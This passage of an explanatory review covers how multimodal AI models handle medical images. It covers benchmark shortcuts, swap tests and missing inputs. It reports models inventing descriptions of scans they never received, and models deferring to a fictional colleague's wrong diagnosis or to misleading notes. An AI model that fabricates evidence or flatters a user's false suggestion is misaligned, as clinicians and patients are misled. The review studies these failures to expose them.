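If certain MicroVQA questions gave away their answers, the three models should have succeeded on the same ones. Their successes overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. B-Clean kept 23% of the questions, and it would have kept 21% if the successes had been independent. This suggests that many MicroVQA questions help a model rule out some options, but that few give the answer away completely. The overlap was greater on MedXpertQA-MM, where B-Clean kept 26% of the questions, compared with the 18% expected if successes were independent.

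Removing the questions that a model answers correctly without the image also lowers its score by removing lucky guesses. Suppose a model reads half of the images perfectly and, for the other half, makes the same random guess it would make without an image. With five options, it scores 60%. After the evaluator deletes every question the model guessed correctly without the image, the model scores 50%, even though the questions contained no clues to the answers.

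This also explains how GPT-5.1 could score 15.4% (about 37 of 240) on the remaining MicroVQA questions, less than the 20% expected from guessing. It had answered all of these questions incorrectly without the image, so repeating its answers would have scored zero. Adding the image rarely led it to the correct answer, but questions that three models all fail are also likely to be unusually hard or to have errors in the answer key.

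Asadi and colleagues note that the models' rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both changes involved GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ended up 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro (about five questions) and 2.0 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM (about ten questions). Such small gaps could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after the deletions. The researchers recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

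### Clues in the answer options

Editing a suspected clue gives better evidence than deleting questions. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,706 questions from six medical benchmarks. Across 13 configurations of open models, average accuracy was 62.6% with all inputs, 54.0% without the image, 43.8% without the question text and 29.7% with only the answer options. Removing the question text lowered accuracy about twice as much as removing the image.

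In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to edit the options so that the correct one no longer stood out, and kept only edits that preserved the medical content and the right answer. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. The models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.9 points less often, so they were responding to the edits, not just making more errors in general. Removing clues from extreme wording, such as "always" or "never" in a wrong option, reduced accuracy by 3.5 points. The researchers acknowledge that the edits may also have made some wrong options more medically plausible.

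They then filtered and repaired questions from three of the benchmarks to produce a set of 1,000. Without images, accuracy on this set was 5.2%, far below chance, so selection probably explains part of the decline here too. Accuracy with the complete question was only 26.6%. The researchers classified 70 errors and attributed 29 mainly to problems with the question or its data, which supports the concern that filtering for difficulty also concentrates faulty questions.

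### Stress tests on two journal quizzes

The Microsoft-led study by Gu and colleagues, which included the image swaps on *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) questions, also removed images and altered the answer options. It used 743 questions from the NEJM Image Challenge and 1,141 from a similar quiz in the medical journal *JAMA*. Clinicians selected 175 NEJM questions they agreed required the image. The table gives percentage accuracy with and without the image.

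| Model | JAMA | NEJM | NEJM, image required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 66.3 → 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 → 74.9 | 80.0 → 65.0 | 67.4 → 37.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 61.7 → 37.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 80.5 → 78.4 | 75.9 → 66.5 | 58.9 → 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 → 68.9 | 66.9 → 37.3 | 46.3 → 3.4 |

A sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, scored below 40% on both quizzes even with images.

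The small drops on JAMA are not necessarily a fault in the models. In a separate review, clinicians rated JAMA questions as demanding a lot of reasoning but mostly answerable from the text. A model that makes the diagnosis from a good case description is using legitimate evidence. The results on the 175 selected NEJM questions are harder to explain, because the text offers little beyond "What is the diagnosis?" and random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

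GPT-4o scored lowest, at 3.4%, because it often refused to answer without the image. In a clinic, however, that would be the safest behaviour of any model in the table.

Gu and colleagues next shuffled the answer options. Without images, accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 and did not change for o4-mini. They interpret the drops as a sign that the models rely on the position of the options. However, 6 points is about 10 of the 175 questions, and with images the changes ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 5, so random variation could explain much of the change.

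Replacing wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions had a much larger effect. As the number of replacements rose from zero to four, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell steadily from 37.7% to 20.0%, which is exactly chance. The original wrong options must have helped the model find the right answer. It might have noticed which diagnosis had most in common with the others, or recognized a published quiz question from its set of options.

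With images, the same replacements raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%. Unrelated options are easier to rule out, so this increase doesn't prove that GPT-5 can make difficult diagnoses. But with four unrelated options, adding the image raised accuracy from 20.0% to 90.9%, which is strong evidence that GPT-5 used the image.

In another version, Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". Without images, accuracy rose by 5 percentage points for GPT-5 and by 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, but fell by 3 for o3. They conclude that the models treated "Unknown" as a wrong answer that was easy to rule out, not as a chance to abstain. Random guessing among four options instead of five would raise expected accuracy by about 5 points.

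The researchers also asked the models to reason step by step on about 100 questions from the NEJM quiz and VQA-RAD. This reduced accuracy for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. They found that some explanations for correct answers described features that were not in the images.

### When text alone beats text with an image

Adding an image can also make a model's answers worse. In *Why Text Prevails*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 11 systems with text alone, an image alone and both. One task was to classify people in OASIS-3, a brain-imaging dataset, as having normal cognition, mild impairment or dementia. The other was to identify all the conditions present in MIMIC-CXR X-rays, using 14 possible labels.

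On the X-ray task, eight of the 11 systems did worse with both inputs than with text alone, two did better and one scored zero either way. GPT-4o fell from 46.0% to 41.0%, and a system in which several copies of GPT-4o debate the answer fell from 59.0% to 16.0%. On the dementia task, five systems did better with both inputs and six did worse. GPT-4o rose from 80.1% to 83.1% and the debating system from 57.1% to 79.7%. The paper's conclusion that text alone "consistently" does best is therefore too strong.

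The comparison also favoured text. For the dementia task, the text consisted of cognitive and psychological test results, and for the X-ray task, it consisted of the written findings from the same X-ray. This probably gave text the same advantage as in the earlier ADNI and radiology-report examples. The images were low-resolution, and each three-dimensional brain scan was reduced to three slices.

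GPT-4o scored 12.8% when given only the brain images, far below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. It scored 57.3% after the researchers added three labelled examples to the prompt, so the original score was a poor measure of how much the model could get from the images. The large drops on the X-ray task still show that adding an image can make a system wrongly answer a question it would get right from the text alone.

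### Faulty benchmarks or faulty models

The results support two interpretations. The fault may lie with the benchmarks, whose questions contain too many clues to the answers, which a capable model will naturally use, or with the models, which ignore the images or make them up.

High accuracy without images is mainly evidence that the questions can be answered without them. A model that relies on the text when it has no scan may still use a scan when it has one, so an auditor needs a swap test to find out whether the model ignores the scans it receives. Mirages, in which a model describes a scan it never received, are however a fault in the model, even if the case description makes the diagnosis obvious.

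Testing the same models on different benchmarks helps to separate the two explanations. In Ahmed and colleagues' test of five models, images raised accuracy by 77 points on questions about scanned documents, 36 on chest X-ray questions from VQA-RAD, 13 on ReXVQA and only 1 on MedXpertQA-MM. These models can clearly use images, so differences between the questions must explain part of the variation. But Gemini 3 Pro gained 40 points from the images in MedXpertQA-MM, so those images contain a lot of useful evidence. The five models may have been unable to interpret them, and the short limit on most of the models' answers may also have lowered their scores.

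The opposite comparison keeps the questions the same and changes the model. Pokrywka and colleagues collected 286 questions with images from Polish specialist exams for doctors and dentists, and judged that 140 of them depended mainly on the image. The table gives percentage accuracy on those 140, where chance is 20%.

| Model | Without image | With image | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 42.9 | 72.1 | 29.3 |
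| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning on | 54.3 | 73.6 | 19.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 36.4 | 47.1 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45.0 | 52.1 | 7.1 |

The questions are the same in every row, so they cannot explain why GPT-5.6 Sol gained four times as much from the images as Qwen3.5 with reasoning off. Qwen3.5 made less use of the images, either because it neglected them or because it couldn't read them well. Every model did much better than chance without images, even on questions chosen because they depend on images. Memorized exam questions could contribute to this. A check found little sign of memorization, but the only OpenAI model it covered was the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano.

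Better questions might not fix every cause of mirages. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest that models sometimes answer from clues in the text and sometimes form an internal stand-in for the missing image. They examined two open models while the models had the image. To label each reply, they checked what the model did with the same question without the image. The reply was mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words, and not mirage-like if it asked for the missing image. They then paired wordings of the same question that led to different labels.

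A simple classifier that compared the model's internal activations could tell the two apart in 96% to 97% of pairs on VQA-RAD, but only 71% to 76% on MedXpertQA-MM. Ben-Levi and colleagues think the imagined images are more common on VQA-RAD, where questions contain few clues. The labels are uncertain because a model can read an image properly and still reach the answer it would have given without it. The researchers present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis and leave causal tests to future work.

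Training on questions that give away their answers can also help produce models that ignore the image. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the lowest training loss a model can reach without the image exceeds the lowest loss with it by exactly I(answer; image | question), the conditional mutual information introduced earlier. This difference is small if the training questions give away most answers.

GPT-5.6 Sol appears to be the newest model with published results on medical questions both with and without images. *Sage-Med* (2026) reports higher scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-5.4 on almost all of its measures, but the gains could come from better medical knowledge or better use of images. Gurram's erased-lesion tests, which included GPT-6 Astra, are better evidence that recent models use the image when they have one. Those tests always supplied an image, so they don't test whether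 the models would notice a missing one.

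## When the text contradicts the image

If a note and an X-ray both point to pneumonia, a model that uses only the note, one that uses only the X-ray and one that weighs both will all answer pneumonia. Most test cases pair inputs that agree, so a high score doesn't show which inputs a model uses. When the note suggests pneumonia but the X-ray looks clear, the note-only and X-ray-only models give opposite answers, and a model that weighs both should be less certain.

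When its inputs conflict, a well-designed system can answer with lower confidence, alert the clinician to the disagreement, or decline to answer. The best choice depends on how harmful a mistake would be. In the invented example with a laboratory test and a scan, the laboratory result is wrong for 2.7% of patients when the two agree and 30.8% when they conflict. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a referral to a specialist as a loss of 0.2. The system should then refer anyone whose chance of a wrong answer is above 20%, which is the 26% of patients with conflicting results. The average loss per patient is 0.74 × 0.027 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.072. A model that ignores the scan assigns everyone a 10% chance of error, so it refers nobody and has an average loss of 0.10.

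A conflict can also mean that someone attached another patient's text. That text is not evidence about this patient, however convincing it sounds, so the system should report the mismatch.

### Misleading suggestions and case histories

Buckley and colleagues tested whether misleading text could override an image in GPT-4V Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model. On the NEJM Image Challenge, the model scored 63% with the image and text, 48% with text alone and 37% with the image alone. It did as well with the image alone as with both when the question was little more than "What is the diagnosis?", and as well with the text alone when the questions were longest. So the model did use images, but mainly when the text contained little information. For two versions of GPT-4V, adding the images to 69 long, detailed hospital cases either made no difference or lowered performance.

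The conflict test added a wrong suggestion from a fictional colleague to the 348 questions that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image alone. Accuracy fell to 27%, and the model chose the colleague's answer in 68% of cases. With invented patient histories that suggested the wrong disease, accuracy was 6.8%.

The starting accuracy was 100% only because Buckley and colleagues had selected questions the model got right, which exaggerates the fall. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. If the model could reliably answer some questions and guessed the rest at random from five options, an image-only score of 37% implies that it could reliably answer about 21% and guessed another 16% correctly. It would then get only about 66% of the same 348 questions right on a second attempt with no misleading text. The drop from 66% would still be large.

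### Reports swapped between patients

*On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called Selective Modality Shifting. It takes a patient with a yes-or-no label and replaces either the text or the image with that of a patient who has the opposite label. The original label still counts as the right answer. If accuracy falls much further after the text swap than after the image swap, the model relies mainly on text.

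The researchers tested six open models, two of them built for medicine, on 10,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 2,000 eye scans from FairVLMed, a glaucoma dataset. Swapping the text reduced accuracy far more than swapping the image, and pushed some models well below random guessing. For Qwen2-VL and LLaVA 1.5, more than 60% of all X-ray cases went from right to wrong. The gap between the two swaps was smaller for LLaVA-Med, a medical model.

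Restrepo and colleagues used the same method in their 2026 study of eight models. Swapping the X-ray had changed few answers, but swapping the text reduced accuracy to between 17% and 34%.

The table gives percentage accuracy for five of the models. The last column is the expected score for a model that ignores the X-ray. For example, GPT-5 answers correctly from the text 83% of the time, so if it always followed the wrong patient's text, it would be right 17% of the time.

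| Model | Matching X-ray and text | Text only | Swapped text | Expected if the model ignores the X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83 | 83 | 18 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 83 | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen2-VL | 81 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78 | 78 | 20 | 22 |
| MedGemma | 76 | 81 | 28 | 19 |

Four of the five models scored almost the same as they would have without the X-ray. MedGemma did somewhat better, so the X-ray had some influence on its answers.

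The study defines its flip rate as the share of correct answers that became wrong, but the reported values look more like shares of all cases. Gemini 3 Pro's flip rate was 66.0%, and its accuracy also fell by 66 points, a drop equal to about 80% of its correct answers. The 2% to 15.5% of answers that changed after the X-ray swap are probably also shares of all cases, so the share of correct answers that changed would be somewhat higher.

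### When the text is stronger evidence

These scores don't prove that GPT-5 treated the X-ray as worthless. It was right 67% of the time with the X-ray alone and 83% with the text alone. Suppose each input gives a yes or no, with independent errors that are equally common in normal and abnormal cases. The odds that the text is right are 0.83 / 0.17 = 4.9, and the odds for the X-ray are 0.67 / 0.33 = 2.0. When the two conflict, the odds favour the text by 4.9 / 2.0 = 2.4 to 1, so a model that weighed both inputs perfectly would follow the text every time and would also score 17% after the text swap.

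A model that weighed both the text and the X-ray would be about 91% confident when they agreed and 71% confident when they conflicted. A model that ignored the X-ray would be 83% confident in both situations.

The 2025 study did examine confidence, using the probabilities the models assigned to "yes" and "no". It sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

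calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Restrepo and colleagues found that calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, became worse after the text swap, with many confident errors. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers but only 30% of them are right, the calibration gap for that group is 60 points. For LLaVA-Med and Llama 3.2, the relationship between confidence and accuracy reversed, so that more confident answers were less likely to be right.

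Some of this error comes from the design of the test. A model trained on reports that are usually right will be overconfident in an experiment where every report is wrong, even if it gives the X-ray reasonable weight. Researchers could check whether the model detects the conflict by pairing the same X-ray with a matching report and with a conflicting one, then comparing the model's confidence in the two cases.

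Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated the strength of the evidence from bias toward one input. They gave four small open models 2,765 everyday questions for which a text passage and an image supported different answers. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages to varying degrees, then fitted the formula

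preference for the text's answer = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + prior

Here e_T measures how far the text alone moves the model, and e_V measures how far the image alone moves it. Positive values favour the text's answer. The weights β_T and β_V show how much of each effect remains when the model receives both inputs, and the prior is the model's preference given only the question.

For example, if e_T is 3, e_V is −2 and the prior is zero, a model with β_T = 0.8 and β_V = 1.1 gets 2.4 − 2.2 = 0.2. It follows the text even though it gives the image more weight, because the text provides stronger evidence. Barua and colleagues found cases like this. Their formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation in the models' preferences on new combinations of blur and noise. A rule in which the model follows only the stronger input explained 45% to 61%, so the models were apparently combining both inputs.

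Models can also give the image too little weight. For a numerical estimate, *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) gives the ideal weight for the text as

text weight = (1 / text variance) / (1 / text variance + 1 / image variance)

If estimates from the text are typically off by 2 cm and estimates from the image by 1 cm, the text should get a weight of (1/2²) / (1/2² + 1/1²) = 0.2, and the image 0.8. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compared six models with an ideal observer on a task that involved reading a marker's position from an image of a ruler. The models gave the image average weights of 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal weights were 0.15 to 0.54. All six gave the image more weight when it was more reliable, and the two that read the ruler worst gave it weights furthest below the ideal.

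Neither study used medical images, but the distinction matters for a hospital. A model that reads X-rays poorly may be right to give them less weight, and it needs to get better at reading them. If it reads them well but still follows a less reliable note, the problem is how it combines the two.

### True and false context for the same X-ray

The swap tests measure only the harm from wrong text. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) also measures what a model gains by using text, because it pairs each X-ray with both reliable and misleading context. A radiologist selected 240 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, confirmed one finding in each and chose a plausible but false alternative. The radiologist then rewrote the clinical indication, the previous report and a preliminary note to suggest the false finding. The misleading visual context was either a previous X-ray from a different patient or an arrow that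 pointed to the wrong place.

Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose among 12 possible findings. For each model, the table covers only the cases it answered correctly from the X-ray alone. It gives the average percentage of those answers that became wrong after the researchers added context, and the percentage of errors under misleading context that matched the false finding.

| Added context | Wrong after reliable version | Wrong after misleading version | Difference (points) | Errors matching the false finding |
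|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical indication | 31.3 | 45.6 | 14.3 | 64.2 |
| Previous report | 28.1 | 60.9 | 32.8 | 64.7 |
| Preliminary note | 13.3 | 78.1 | 64.8 | 85.3 |
| Previous X-ray | 29.2 | 35.7 | 6.5 | 18.0 |
| Arrow on the X-ray | 42.4 | 61.7 | 19.3 | 16.5 |

The differences are better evidence than the raw error rates because many answers were unstable even with reliable context. Without context, the models answered correctly for only 8% to 36% of the X-rays, and random guessing would get 8%. Many of their correct answers were probably guesses that any change to the prompt could have changed. The misleading indication therefore did much less damage than its 45.6% error rate suggests, but the misleading note had a large effect however the figures are read.

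Lee and colleagues emphasize that text led models toward a particular false diagnosis, while images mostly caused scattered errors. Part of that difference may come from the materials, since a note can name a disease but an arrow only marks a location. The researchers also did not test whether the models could recognize the false finding when shown only the other patient's X-ray.

The results also show why following text can pay. GPT-5.5 scored 30.4% with the X-ray alone, 70.8% with a correct preliminary note and 10.8% with a misleading one. If a share q of notes is correct, the notes help overall when

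70.8q + 10.8(1 − q) > 30.4

GPT-5.5 scores higher with the notes than from the X-ray alone when more than about a third of the notes are correct. If 90% were correct, it would score about 65%, more than double its score from the X-ray alone. However, the correct notes came from the X-ray's own report, so they nearly gave away the answer. GPT-5.5 would be of little help to a hospital that wanted it to catch mistakes in notes, because it identified the true finding in only 10.8% of the cases with a misleading note.

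### Irrelevant reports

Text can also affect an answer when it contains no useful information about the image. In the 2026 study, Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented reports of earlier examinations: a brain MRI, an abdominal CT, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and a previous chest X-ray. The invented reports were normal if the current chest X-ray was abnormal, and abnormal if it was normal.

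With all five reports, LLaVA 1.5's accuracy fell from 79% to 66% and MedGemma 1.5's from 85% to 71%. GPT-5 lost only two points (86% to 84%) and Gemini 3 Pro only one (86% to 85%). These newer general-purpose models could therefore ignore most of the text, although they had followed a swapped report almost every time. The previous chest X-ray also has some relevance, since a doctor would reasonably consider one from a few months earlier.

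The wording of the question also affected the answers. In the swap experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered fairly consistently across four phrasings of the same request, with agreement scores of about 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Janus-Pro, a small open model, scored 0.05.

### A brain scan that was only mentioned

*Prompts Without Evidence* studied text that claimed a scan was available, testing 12 open models on two tasks with participants from research cohorts. The models had to distinguish 701 people with major depression from 1,071 controls, and 487 people with cognitive decline from 849 without it. Earlier research gave little reason to expect that the brain scans could settle either diagnosis.

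The models first received clinical and demographic data as text. The researchers then added a statement that MRI data were available, without supplying any. In further versions, they added a picture of the brain and measurements of its regions, or replaced the picture with an unrelated image, such as a photograph of a dog.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity with equal weight, for two small models tested without images. The last row is a calculated score for a model that gives everyone the diagnosis.

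| Statement added to the clinical data | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, depression | Ministral-3-3B, depression | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, decline | Ministral-3-3B, decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.064 | 0.262 | 0.504 |
| MRI is available | 0.728 | 0.480 | 0.589 | 0.541 |
| Functional MRI is available (false) | 0.702 | 0.361 | 0.379 | 0.569 |
| A remark about the weather | 0.056 | 0.031 | 0.148 | 0.425 |
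| Diagnosis for everyone | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.534 | 0.534 |

Mentioning a scan raised Qwen's score on the depression task by 0.575. Also supplying the picture and measurements gave 0.723, which was no better than the mention alone. Larger models' scores changed much less. Replacing the brain picture with an unrelated image did not consistently lower performance.

F1 overstates how much Qwen's diagnosis improved. Without the statement, Qwen missed most of the people with depression. With it, Qwen's average probability of depression rose both for people who had it and for those who did not. This shift alone could raise F1 considerably, because Qwen had so rarely given the diagnosis before. But Qwen's F1 of 0.728 is well above the 0.567 that diagnosing everyone would give, so it must also have used the clinical data. The statement seems to have prompted Qwen to make better use of evidence it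 already had. Ministral's F1 on the same task was 0.480, so there is no similar evidence that it did the same.

The statement also accounted for more than 90% of the two models' improvement in calibration error on the depression task. Qwen's error fell from 0.376 to 0.164 with the statement and to 0.155 with the full imaging information. An auditor who compared just the text-only and full versions would wrongly credit the scan with the whole improvement.

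The researchers tried to remove this behaviour with preference training, which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. They built 17,202 pairs from the cognitive-decline data. The preferred answers were correct and came from models that had received only the clinical data, while the rejected ones mentioned MRI findings or brain measurements. After training on these pairs, Qwen no longer mentioned either in the depression test.

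After training that penalized talking about scans, whether accurately or not, the model's score without a scan statement rose from 0.153 to 0.459. Its score with the statement fell from 0.728 to 0.496, and its score with the full imaging information fell from 0.723 to 0.477. All three new scores were lower than the model would have got by diagnosing everyone with depression. The researchers could not tell whether the training had also stopped the model from using the cue as it had before, or had only suppressed the words and some useful information with them.

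### Whether models notice a conflict

A model that follows the wrong input can still be useful if it warns the clinician that the text and image conflict. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) paired 203 orthopaedic case histories with images of the wrong body part, such as a knee injury with a shoulder MRI, and asked models for a diagnosis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected the mismatch in 35.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 8.8% and Qwen2-VL in 1.0%. These are older models, and they were not asked to check the image against the text.

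Telling a model more directly to prioritize the image may help. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to prefer the X-ray if the context disagreed with it, the error rate on 73 cases it had originally answered correctly fell from 76.7% to 41.1% with misleading notes, and from 54.8% to 37.0% with misleading previous reports. Only describing the X-ray as the primary evidence made no clear difference, and a similar instruction had little effect in Restrepo and colleagues' 2026 study. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the test with reliable context, so telling GPT-5.5 to prefer the X-ray may also have made it ignore useful text.

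*When Prompts Mislead* (Park and Park, 2026) reports a small test in which asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help. FundusExpert-1B, a small eye-image model, had to identify whether each of 100 retinal photographs showed bleeding or drusen, which are yellow deposits. With an outline drawn around the lesion, its accuracy was 75%. Adding a true statement about the finding raised accuracy to 85%, while adding a false one lowered it to 46%. Accuracy fell further, to 36%, when the model was also asked to describe the lesions step by step. A model that always followed the false statement would have scored zero, so the image still had some influence on the answers.

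Another option is a separate system that only looks for disagreements. The checker in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) compares a radiology report with an image classifier's scores for nine findings. It flags a high score for a finding that the report omits, denies or describes as uncertain, and a low score for a finding that the report affirms. It does not determine which is right, so a clinician has to review each flag. Its usefulness depends on the classifier, which could miss the same findings as the radiologist.

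### Doctors also rely on text

Doctors also sometimes follow misleading patient histories, but following a credible history is often right. In the persistent disagreements that Raju and colleagues examined, for instance, siding with the text was wrong only once, in an abnormal case that the image-only model had caught. If a model makes the same mistakes as a careful doctor would with the same evidence, its reliance on text is not a flaw specific to the model.

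The vignette and swap experiments can't rule out that human readers would be misled by the text too. A detailed history or a radiologist's report is strong evidence, and a reader would have no reason to expect it to be wrong every time, as it was in these experiments. Buckley and colleagues compared GPT-4V Turbo with people on the original questions but not on the misleading ones, and the swap studies had no human readers.

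*MC-CXR* provides a partial answer because it measures the benefit of true text and the harm of false text on the same X-rays. It shows that the models often abandoned a correct answer, but it does not show that doctors would have kept theirs. The models also read the X-rays so poorly that following the note instead was often sensible.

Models' failures are harder to excuse when the text carried no evidence. A false statement that functional MRI data exist gives a doctor no evidence about whether a research participant has depression, yet it greatly changed the small models' answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro largely passed a similar test, which used invented reports about wrists and knees. An orthopaedic surgeon should also notice that a knee history doesn't match a shoulder MRI, although Wang and colleagues did not test any surgeons on this.

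Researchers could compare doctors and models directly by giving both the same images and notes, with a known share of the notes wrong. If both were told that 80% of the notes were right, the odds would be four to one in favour of a note's diagnosis before anyone looked at the image. They should then overrule the note only when the image evidence favours the opposite diagnosis by more than four to one, and should report less confidence as the evidence approaches that point.

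## When the favoured input is missing or changes in use

A model that relies on one input works only if that input is available and means the same thing in use as it did in training. When either condition fails, the model usually still returns an answer, so its users may not notice the problem.

### How often inputs are missing

Many patients lack at least one of the inputs that a multimodal model expects. Wang and Yang (2025) found in *MoE-Health* that only 37.4% of 31,088 admissions in MIMIC-IV had all three of structured records, clinical notes and a chest X-ray. In *A Clinical Point Cloud Paradigm for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction* (2026), which also uses MIMIC data, 56% of the 25,172 stays in the training set lacked at least one modality.

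The rate depends on which patients and inputs researchers include. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness*, studied 20,000 adults who left hospital alive, whether or not they had needed intensive care. Only 6.5% had all four inputs: structured records, a discharge summary, a radiology report and an X-ray. The table covers the five common combinations of inputs, and its last column shows how well the model predicted readmission in a test set of 4,000 of these patients.

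| Available inputs | Patients | Readmitted within 30 days | AUROC for readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 4,734 | 13.4% | 0.723 |
| Records and radiology report | 2,222 | 8.7% | 0.820 |
| Records and discharge summary | 2,468 | 12.7% | 0.665 |
| Records, summary and radiology report | 9,209 | 14.4% | 0.809 |
| All four | 1,293 | 20.7% | 0.822 |

Inputs do not go missing at random. Patients with all four inputs had a readmission rate of 20.7%, compared with 13.3% for everyone else, probably in part because doctors order more tests for sicker patients. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, makes the related point that if a laboratory result is missing because a clinician thought the test unnecessary, its absence reflects a medical judgment.

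Whether an input is available also depends on cost and location. Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) note in *Loud or Silent?* that almost every clinic can record the heart's electrical signal with an electrocardiogram (ECG). An echocardiogram, an ultrasound video of the heart, needs equipment and expertise concentrated in well-resourced places.

Some gaps come from how researchers assembled the data. MIMIC-CXR covers only the years 2011 to 2016, and only patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department. A patient with no X-ray in the linked dataset may therefore have had one in the hospital.

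A model can learn from which inputs are missing. When Liang, Pan and Xiong gave their model this information and changed how it combined the inputs, its AUROC for readmission rose from 0.706 to 0.735. But the link between missing inputs and risk depends on local habits in collecting data. Suppose a model predicted readmission only from whether all four inputs were present, with a risk of 20.7% if they were and 13.3% if not. If the hospital then began collecting all four for everyone, the model would give every patient a risk of 20.7%. The average risk in this cohort is 13.7%, so the estimates would be about 50% too high on average, even though the patients had not changed.

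### Inputs that arrive too late

A stored dataset can include a patient's discharge summary alongside the first day's X-ray and blood tests, although a doctor writes the summary at the end of the stay, often after the event that the model is supposed to predict. A model trained to predict death in hospital could learn to rely on the summary, which reveals the outcome, and would score very well in testing because of this label leakage. When the model is used on a patient's second day, the summary is a missing modality because it has not yet been written, and the model must use other inputs from which it had little reason to learn.

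*MoE-Health* shows how this could happen. Wang and Yang describe using data from the first 48 hours after admission, but they list discharge summaries among their clinical notes. A summary could fall within that window only if the patient left hospital or died during it. One of their tasks is to predict death within 48 hours, so if the model received such summaries, their presence alone would reveal a lot about the outcome.

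Liang, Pan and Xiong predict events after discharge, so they can legitimately use the discharge summary. But they accept summaries dated up to 24 hours after the patient has left, and they describe their data as retrospective for this reason. A hospital that wanted to estimate readmission risk before sending a patient home could not count on having the summary.

Diagnosis codes are also often unavailable when a model has to make its prediction. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) excludes them from a model that uses data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death. The codes in MIMIC-IV have no timestamps, and hospitals typically assign them at discharge. An audit for the same study found that an earlier version of the model had received the total length of the intensive care stay, which nobody knows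 until the stay ends.

*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) points out that discharge plans can appear in earlier progress notes, and that a filter that removes discharge summaries and explicit discharge terms may miss indirect clues there.

The rule for choosing notes can itself reveal the outcome. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) predicts whether patients will go home the day after elective spine surgery. It uses only notes from the day of surgery for patients who did, and excludes notes from the day before discharge onward for those who stayed longer. Read literally, this rule would admit notes from the second and third days after surgery for a patient who went home on the fifth. The existence of those notes shows that the patient did not go home on the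 first day. Using the same cut-off time after surgery for every patient would avoid this.

An input can also arrive in time but add little to what the staff already know. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives the example of predicting death when staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw care.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's reliance on clinicians' judgment from leakage. A blood culture order is legitimate evidence that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. But a doctor who orders the test already suspects an infection, so a warning based on the order comes too late to prompt that suspicion.

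An early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning tool that uses health records, had an AUROC of 0.62 when researchers counted all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they excluded predictions made after the first evidence that staff were planning treatment.

Leaving out those predictions also changes the mix of patients, so the drop does not measure exactly how much the model relied on clinicians' judgment. Not every model has this weakness. An updated version of the tool lost only about 0.02 when researchers stopped counting at the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

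These signals can be very informative. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models given only administrative data and the activity of the care team came close to published benchmarks for models that used the full record. A fusion model could therefore plausibly learn to rely on such activity and neglect a scan, even though the scan would be more useful before anyone suspects the disease.

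### Loud and silent failures

*Loud or Silent?* proposes a way to test what happens when an input disappears from a model that a hospital already uses. Its example is a model that estimates ejection fraction, the percentage of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that the chamber pushes out with each beat. The cut-off for one type of heart failure is an ejection fraction of 40% or less.

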